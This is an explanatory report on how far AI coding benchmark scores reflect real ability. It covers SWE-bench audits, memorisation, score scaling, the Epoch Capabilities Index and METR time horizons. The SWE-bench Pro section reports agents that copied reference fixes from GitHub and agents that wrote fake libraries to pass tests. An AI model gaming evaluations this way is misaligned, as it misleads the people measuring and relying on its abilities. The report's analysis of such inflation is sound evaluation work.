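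The best evidence on the wider industry comes from a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written. Inc. Russia reports from the same survey that 82% said staff still manually checked most or all AI-written code, so many companies evidently use both kinds of review.

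The human checks are often shallow. In the LeadDev survey, 58% said reviewers understood the general purpose of the code without following every detail, and 11% said they mainly checked whether it ran and passed its tests. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if people think review is a problem. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* describes a survey by another vendor, TestMu AI, in which 81% of teams admitted merging AI-written code they did not fully understand.

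Even the team that builds Claude Code still spends much of its effort on checking. In a June 2026 talk cited in O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, Fiona Fung, one of the team's engineering directors, said that writing code rarely slowed them down any more, but that verification, code review and security now did. As of November 2026, five months after the leading score on SWE-bench Verified reached 95%, the industry as a whole was therefore not yet routinely delegating work to AI without supervision.

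### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The 95% score is surprising because OpenAI considers a good share of the tasks close to impossible. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI ran o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

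In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One task, from the code-checking tool Pylint, is to make a program read Python's type annotations when it draws diagrams. The hidden tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution fails if it uses another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. For example, the description of a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, covers one fault, but the tests cover all three that the human programmer's patch repaired.

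OpenAI chose to audit tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If those 82 were unsolvable and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, slightly above the best score at the end of 2025. Claude Fable 5 scored 95%, which is 475 tasks. Only 418 tasks are outside the flawed group, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones.

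A model can pass a flawed task without having seen the answer by guessing what the tests require, since programmers in a well-kept project tend to name things in predictable ways. It can also pass by reproducing a memorized answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

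To find out how common such memorization was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task, with up to fifteen turns to draw out details that the prompts had not supplied. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced a code comment from the changed file. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to its tasks in training.

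Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested whether models depend on fixes they can recall when prompted. They disguised the projects by rewording the task descriptions, renaming files and functions, shuffling the order of the code and rewriting the parts near the fault, without changing what the program did. GPT-5.1 fell from 44.6% to 36.2% on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell by 14.4 points, but the researchers ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

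Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the new ones to arrive at the same patch. To check whether the disguise simply made the projects harder to read, the researchers applied it to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model's score stayed at 17.3%. This is useful evidence against that explanation, but the test was weak because the model solved only 19 of the new tasks. If its score had fallen in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer, a difference that chance could easily hide.

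Familiarity raised these models' scores by roughly 6 to 11 points across the full benchmark, too little to explain a rise from 33% to 95%. It probably doesn't explain most of the jump in April 2026 either. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that it used a Claude model to look for signs of memorised solutions and concluded that memorisation did not account for the improvement. Mythos Preview also scored 24 points more than Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI had found much less contamination.

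### Broken tasks and copied answers on SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro partly because none of the models it tested could recite a complete fix from it, but the benchmark's tasks had other faults. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks, which began with an automatic filter that flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

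Some of the faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a task from the Open Library project whose description called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

Claude Fable 5's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, more than either the agent-assisted review or the engineers judged sound. It must have passed at least 56 tasks that the review judged broken, and at least 105 that the engineers did. This is possible partly because "broken" includes tasks that are too easy to pass. The engineers named low test coverage as the main fault in about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the model has to add a cache, which stores data that a program uses often. The tests cover only what happens when something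 goes wrong, so a cache that never stores or returns anything passes.

Agents could also copy the fix instead of writing it. Each task comes from a public project that has since been repaired, and the test environment sometimes contained the project's later history, including the fix. An agent with internet access could also download the repaired version. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for almost 16 points of its score. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because of such copying.

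These faults push scores in both directions, so subtracting the broken share does not correct a published score. Dan and colleagues, who work mainly at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, repaired the benchmark. They changed 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the original set. That is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but 228 of the repaired tasks had faults only in the grading set-up or environment. When they rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had never seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone.

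The repairs often turned failures into successes. In one task, a program lists the applications installed on a Mac. The tests required the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". None of the earlier systems had solved the task, but all five systems the researchers tried solved it once the instructions mentioned the ".app" ending. The old grading program had also failed 44 runs because the agent had sensibly edited a file that the hidden tests needed to change.

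Dan and colleagues also cut off internet access and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the project. Without the fresh copy, some agents that could not download a software library would have passed by writing a fake one. With copying blocked and the known faults repaired or removed, the best systems still solved nearly every task, and Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the remaining 642 (99.4%). The leading score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to saturation in thirteen months. The models may still have learned some of the fixes in training, since the projects are older than the models.

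### Harder replacements, lower scores

Several teams have since built benchmarks from unpublished work. DeepSWE, from the start-up Datacurve, consists of 113 tasks that its developers wrote from scratch for 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, every model uses the same scaffold and attempts each task four times without internet access, and the graders accept any code that behaves correctly. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that when the benchmark appeared in May 2026, GPT-5.5 led with 70%, sixteen points ahead of the next model.

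That was lower than the leading scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, but higher than two other results for GPT-5.5 models. LeoDex gives 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro for GPT-5.5 Pro, and Artificial Analysis had measured only 31% for GPT-5.5 in Codex. On these figures, the model did better on tasks that it could not have memorised or looked up. By early October, Pigott and colleagues note, four models scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on an updated version of DeepSWE, too close to rank. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists a November result of 74.3%, which Anthropic averaged over five trials.

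Pigott and colleagues built ExpertCrowd-SWE, a benchmark with larger tasks than SWE-bench or SWE-bench Pro. Engineers wrote its 100 tasks for projects they knew well and kept 76 of them private. The typical request is 148 words long, but the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. The average human patch changed 33 lines in SWE-bench and 107 in SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.3% when partial credit counts, but it earned full marks in only 26.6% of its runs, which is the figure comparable to an ordinary pass rate. Over five runs per task, it earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and every time on only nine.

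Real-SWE, released in September 2026, goes furthest in imitating company work. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks based on private code licensed from real businesses, which each system attempted eight times. In one task, a billing service has stopped charging tax. The agent has to work out from the code and the connected services how each business on the platform handles tax, charge the right amount, leave exempt customers untaxed and report each settled sale to the tax provider. If the provider rejects an address, the agent's code must report the rejection and still issue the invoice. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, with 38.8%.

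The table shows how the same models scored on the repaired SWE-bench Pro and the two newer benchmarks, though their scaffolds and reasoning settings differed somewhat between benchmarks.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro V2 | ExpertCrowd-SWE, average credit | ExpertCrowd-SWE, runs with full marks | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 46.5% | 8.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 63.7% | 23.4% | 33.8% |
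| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 40.0% | 3.8% | 31.2% |

The benchmarks' tasks differ, so these falls of about 60 points don't prove that the old scores were mostly inflated. Scores on ExpertCrowd-SWE are low partly because its developers picked tasks that current models found hard. Real-SWE's tasks are broader than those in SWE-bench Pro, and its developers describe the instructions as slightly underspecified. Real-SWE also has only ten tasks, so a model that always solves a given task scores ten points higher than if it always failed it.

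Comparisons that keep the type of task roughly the same give better estimates of the inflation. When SWE-bench Pro appeared, Deng and colleagues also tested models on code that companies had never made public. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 22.7% to 17.8%, and GPT-5's from 23.1% to 14.9%. Those drops of five and eight points may partly reflect harder codebases. Together with the experiment on disguised projects, they suggest that familiar code added roughly 5 to 15 points to a typical score, and that copying could add a similar amount where the test environment allowed it. DeepSWE also suggests that the inflation is limited, since the best model solved 70% of its entirely new tasks when first tested. Most of the drop on ExpertCrowd-SWE and Real-SWE therefore comes from harder tasks.

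The harder tasks also separate models that score similarly on the old ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the repaired SWE-bench Pro, less than four percentage points behind Claude Fable 5.1. On Real-SWE, it solved 16.2%, less than half of Claude Fable 5.1's score.

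## Why equal gains in score are unequal gains in ability

Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is much smaller on the repaired SWE-bench Pro than on Real-SWE, partly because the same difference in ability can produce different gaps in percentage scores. A model that already solves nearly everything has few points left to gain, however much it improves. A model that fails nearly everything can also improve a good deal before its score rises. Between these extremes, a modest improvement can add many points.

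### From ability to score

Test designers describe this pattern with a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S. They give each test-taker an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, b, on the same scale. Then

chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where e is about 2.718 and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a slope of 1, a system one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%. The first unit of ability therefore adds 23 points, the second 15 and the third only 7.

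A benchmark score is the average of these chances over all the tasks, so it also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model's ability rises from −1 to +1. If every task has a difficulty of 0, its score rises from 27% to 73%. If half the tasks have a difficulty of −3 and the other half +3, the same improvement raises the score only from 45% to 55%, because the model could already do most of the easy half and still can't do most of the hard half. Scores on the second benchmark would plateau, then climb steeply again as the model's ability approached +3.

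SWE-bench Verified is closer to the first case because it consists mostly of short repairs. The time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model, but models tend to become able to solve tasks of similar length at about the same time, and the score then rises quickly.

### Log-odds

The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero. Higher scores have positive log-odds and lower scores negative ones, with no limit in either direction. If all the tasks are equally difficult, the logistic formula rearranges to

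ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

where p is the score as a fraction. Equal gains in log-odds then correspond to equal gains in ability.

The leading score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Its log-odds rose by 2.60, from ln(23.3/76.7) = −1.19 to ln(80.3/19.7) = 1.41, which means the odds of solving a task became about 13 times as high. A rise from 89% to 99% is almost as large in log-odds, at 2.50, although it adds 10 points instead of 57.

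Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.6 percentage points on the repaired SWE-bench Pro (99.1% against 95.5%) and by 22.6 points on Real-SWE (38.8% against 16.2%). In log-odds, the gaps are 1.65 and 1.19, which are fairly close given that Real-SWE has only ten tasks.

Converting scores to log-odds makes luck and small faults matter much more near the ends of the scale. Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 repaired tasks. With two more successes its log-odds would have been 5.77, and with two fewer, 4.66. That four-task difference would change the log-odds by 1.11, more than two-fifths of the rise in log-odds from a score of 23.3% to 80.3%.

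Converting scores to log-odds does not correct for differences between set-ups either. If a better scaffold had raised GPT-5's starting score by 12.5 points, half the gap CAIS measured between its two scaffolds, to about 36%, better models would account for 1.99 of the 2.60 rise in log-odds.

### When the highest possible score is below 100%

The calculation so far assumes a ceiling of 100%. With a lower ceiling, c, the log-odds become ln(p / (c − p)). The same rise in score is then a larger gain in log-odds, because the final score is closer to the ceiling.

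| Assumed ceiling on SWE-bench Pro | Rise in log-odds from 23.3% to 80.3% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.60 |
| 90% | 3.17 |
| 85% | 3.81 |
| 82% | 4.78 |

Most of the increase comes from the final score, because lowering the ceiling from 85% to 82% hardly affects the starting point but leaves the best model 1.7 points below the ceiling instead of 4.7.

The formula gives no result with a ceiling of 70%, because Claude Fable 5 scored more than that. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken might suggest such a ceiling, but the model passed some of the broken tasks.

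Tests that are too easy also create a floor under scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for both the floor and the ceiling on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. It subtracts the score that guessing would earn, then divides by the difference between the highest attainable score and the guessing score. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks. If every model passed all of those tasks, and the ceiling were 100%, the rise would be 2.99 instead of 2.60.

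Copying has the opposite effect. If 10 of Claude Fable 5's 80.3 points came from copied answers to tasks it would otherwise have failed, the rise would be only 2.05. Depending on which of these faults mattered most, the same published scores could represent a rise of about 2 to almost 5. The gain in ability was large under all these assumptions, but a forecast that needs its exact size should not rely on SWE-bench Pro alone.

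### One scale from many benchmarks

Most benchmarks saturate too soon to show a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, proposed a way to join many benchmarks into one long scale. This work became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Their model gives each AI system one number for capability, and each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for slope. The predicted score follows the same S-curve as before, but for a whole benchmark instead of a single task. The slope accounts for the spread in task difficulty, since a benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a flatter curve.

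The method works because people have tested some of the same models on different benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 27% on an old benchmark and model B scores 73%. On a newer benchmark, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is two units above A, and C is two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, even though nobody has tested them on the same benchmark. The method also predicts the missing scores. C should get 95% on the old benchmark, and A should get 5% on the new one.

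Real scores never agree this neatly, and the slopes are unknown too. The researchers therefore estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Ho and colleagues used around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. For a similar index of mathematics problems, Epoch AI minimised a measure of prediction error plus a penalty on extreme values. It set the penalty so that 95% of the slopes fell within a factor of ten of the middle one.

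Ho and colleagues checked the resulting ranking of models against their own experience of using the models, and found it plausible. This is a fairly weak test, because many rankings would look plausible. They also simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress, and the method reliably detected the change within two to three months. Real data are messier than simulated data, as the disputes over the index's recent pace show.

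The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is therefore one-twentieth of the gap between those two models. Ho and colleagues used different units in the paper, where the best models improved by about 0.6 a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the ECI, that difference is about 12 points. An ECI point has no fixed equivalent in percentage points, and converting it into the length of task an agent can complete requires further evidence.

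The next table lists SWE-bench Verified scores beside index values from Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The pairing is approximate for o3 because OpenAI reported the score four months before releasing the model.

| Model | ECI | SWE-bench Verified | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 129.1 | 33.2% | −0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | 134.3 | 49.0% | −0.04 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 71.7% | 0.93 |
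| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 80.9% | 1.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 95.0% | 2.94 |

From the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3, the index rose by 12.8 points and the score by 23. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, the index rose by almost as much, 12.5 points, but the score rose by only 14. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the score rose by nine points and the index by less than three. A forecaster who treated every percentage point as equal would have greatly underestimated the progress made in the first half of 2026.

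Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies capability. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are less than one point apart on the index, yet their published scores on SWE-bench Pro are 58.6% and 80.3%. Copying or a better scaffold may explain some of that gap, and Claude Fable 5 may also be better at programming than its overall rank implies. The index is a good guide to the general pace of AI progress but a poorer guide to a given model's coding ability.

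### How fast the index has risen

Epoch AI first looked for a change of pace in data on 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept the 17 models that had set a new record on release and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines met. The lines fit best when they met on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

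The 90% interval for that speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The two lines account for 96.5% of the variation in the records, but this is weak evidence for a second line, since a single straight line will also fit most series that only go up. Two lines also scored better than one on two standard measures that penalise complexity, one of which gave a Bayes factor of 5.7, which is moderate evidence. Epoch did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve that gradually gets steeper.

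In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data and tested how well each predicted the following six months. Progress had sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Separate lines for reasoning models, such as o3, and for other models described the data best. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate.

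WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up in progress. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train on them. The speed-up is therefore a better basis for forecasting programming benchmark scores than for forecasting progress on parts of the job that no test can check.

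A third Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for earlier ones. The first analysis put the earlier pace at about 8, and the choice of the first model probably explains much of the difference. The first analysis began with models from 2021, so it included the big step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The third began with GPT-4, and the record rose by only 0.3 points in the following year.

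The result also depends on whether the two lines have to meet. In the first analysis they did, and its interval for the date of the break ended before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. If those models caused the speed-up, the method dated it too early. This could easily happen, because lines that have to meet can't show a sudden jump and can only approximate it by bending earlier. The third analysis did not require the lines to meet. On the day the first reasoning models came out, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

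Smaller choices also change the result. Between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the index rose by 11.9 points a year. With GPT-5.5 Pro as the end point, it rose by 14.1 points a year. The values also change when Epoch adds results and refits the index. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points between the first analysis and the third, and GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro, although none of those models had changed.

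An extreme case comes from the forum post *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, which deals with Anthropic's own version of the index. With a break at Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the pace jumps from 15.7 points a year to 67.4. Almost all of that comes from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was about eight points better and came out two months later. A short interval between two releases can turn a single good model into a spectacular yearly rate. On Epoch's index, which uses 37 benchmarks, outside estimates put the same model on the existing trend, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

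### The evidence from inside Anthropic

Later models have made a second speed-up harder to dismiss. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after spending eleven weeks working with the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR comparing the past year's progress on benchmarks with that of the previous two years.

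Drawing on more than the index, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and attributes about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The 80% figure is much less certain than the speed-up.

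The choice of models also affects the estimate. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and METR got a higher figure by including newer models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that, from public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but thinks the internal models rule that out.

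The philosopher Toby Ord has made a similar argument about the full set of scores. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for that gain. This is below METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's way of fitting the scores, which Ord disputes. METR varied the statistical method, the benchmarks and the models, and nearly every version gave a figure close to two. This is good evidence that no single benchmark produced the result, but it doesn't show whether a larger training run should count as part of the trend.

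Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR says Anthropic may have started from behind and been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals did. It adds that the pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's finding against public data, expecting to weaken it, but ended up convinced.

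Outsiders can't check the rest of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defends them in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the index was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. That may well be true, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and NDTV reports some disagreement within METR's team.

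Epoch's public data do not show clearly whether progress sped up a second time across the industry. The record score rose by 12.8 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, then by 18.2 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 appeared in June 2026. But no model in the data had beaten Claude Fable 5 by 1 September, and measuring to that date lowers the second rate to 13.5 points a year, hardly faster than the first.

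## From scores to the length of task an agent can complete

Log-odds and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are better scales for comparing models than percentage points, but neither shows whether an agent can handle a week-long project or only a ten-minute repair. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Several forecasters have therefore tried to convert benchmark scores into time horizons, and METR's later measurements show how accurate those conversions were.

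The hours in a time horizon measure a person's working time, not the agent's. An agent that completes a two-hour task usually finishes several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. A three-second task is to pick out which of four files contains commands for the computer to run. A nine-minute task is to fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

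The researchers then timed contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience, who made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human timings.

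Each model tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Some tasks produce a score on a continuous scale, and for these the researchers set the pass mark at a level that represented human performance. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. The values of h and β are those that best fit the model's results. This is the same S-curve as for benchmark scores, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

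Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. It succeeds on 65% of 30-minute tasks, 77% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. The curve crosses 80% at about 12 minutes, which is the model's 80% time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the gap can be wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, almost eleven times shorter.

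Delegating work without supervision would usually require a success rate much higher than 80%. On the example curve, the 99% horizon is 18 seconds, but the curve is unreliable so far from the middle of the data. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length often gets the same result every time it attempts a particular task. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of 90-minute to three-hour tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern in METR's data on 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome,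 compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Running an agent again on a task it failed therefore helps less than the success rate suggests.

### How fast time horizons have grown

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3 had one of about 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found that the horizons had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

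In January 2026, METR released a revised version with 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. METR remeasured 14 models and kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 207 days | 3.4 times |
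| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update, old and new tasks | 3.6 months | 10 times |

A forecaster could take any of these rates from METR's work, but after one year the highest would give a horizon five times as long as the lowest. Part of the difference is real, because progress has been faster in recent years. The rest depends on which tasks METR used. With the revised tasks, the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new set of tasks and to chance. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper.

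*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, lies between METR's two January figures for recent models. The update therefore supports the fast pace of the past few years, but on its own it does not show that the pace has increased again.

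The update also includes more open-ended tasks, on which models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore a poor guide to work that depends on judgement, such as deciding what a program should do.

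### Predicting a horizon from a benchmark score

SWE-bench Verified includes engineers' estimates of how long its tasks take, so Kwa and colleagues could apply their method to published scores on it. The resulting horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with the 143 days they found for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

They suspect that the engineers' time estimates caused much of this difference. The engineers estimated times for someone who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors had no such preparation, and on the easiest tasks they took much longer than the estimates. Suppose one model has a true horizon of 15 minutes and another, released 286 days later, has a horizon of an hour. The horizon has doubled twice, or once every 143 days. If the time estimates are three times too low for short tasks but correct for long ones, the first model appears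 to have a horizon of five minutes and the doubling time appears to be only 80 days.

Another way to convert a score into a time horizon is to use models whose horizons METR has measured. One informal fit used six: o1, o3, o4-mini and three versions of Claude Sonnet. It plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against the logarithm of its failure rate on SWE-bench Verified, and a straight line accounted for 96% of the variation. On this line, a score of 72.7% corresponds to a horizon of about 110 minutes, and a score of 85% to between 6 and 6.5 hours.

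These two points imply that the horizon quadruples whenever the failure rate halves. A rise in score from 65% to 80% would therefore triple the horizon, while a rise from 80% to 95% would make it 16 times as long. The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores and horizons both rose as newer models came out, and almost any two measures of progress would correlate closely across six models.

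Another informal calculation used the times at which programmers had saved their changes to estimate how long each SWE-bench Verified task had originally taken. It then assumed that a model's success falls with task length at the average rate in METR's data. Under these assumptions, each horizon implies a benchmark score, so one can convert a model's score into a horizon.

The table compares both methods with METR's measurements. For the last three models, the failure-rate predictions extend the line through the two points above.

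| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Predicted from failure rate | Predicted from task lengths | METR's 50% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 1.8 hours | – | 1.3 hours (0.6 to 2.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | just under 4 hours | – | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | just under 4 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | about 38 hours | 34 hours | about 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

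The failure-rate method did fairly well on the first two models. Its predictions were 47% too high for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 30% too low for Claude Opus 4.5, both within METR's intervals. It did badly on Claude Opus 4.6, whose measured horizon was three times the prediction. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 have almost the same SWE-bench Verified score, so no method that uses only this score could have predicted that the newer model's measured horizon would be more than twice as long. METR's intervals for the two models overlap, so the true difference may be smaller.

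For Claude Mythos Preview, both methods predicted a task length more than twice METR's central estimate, though METR's interval is wide enough to include both predictions. At such high scores, predictions are also sensitive to small changes in the score. At 93.9%, one more percentage point would increase the task length predicted from the failure rate by more than 40%, and the published scores contain errors larger than one point.

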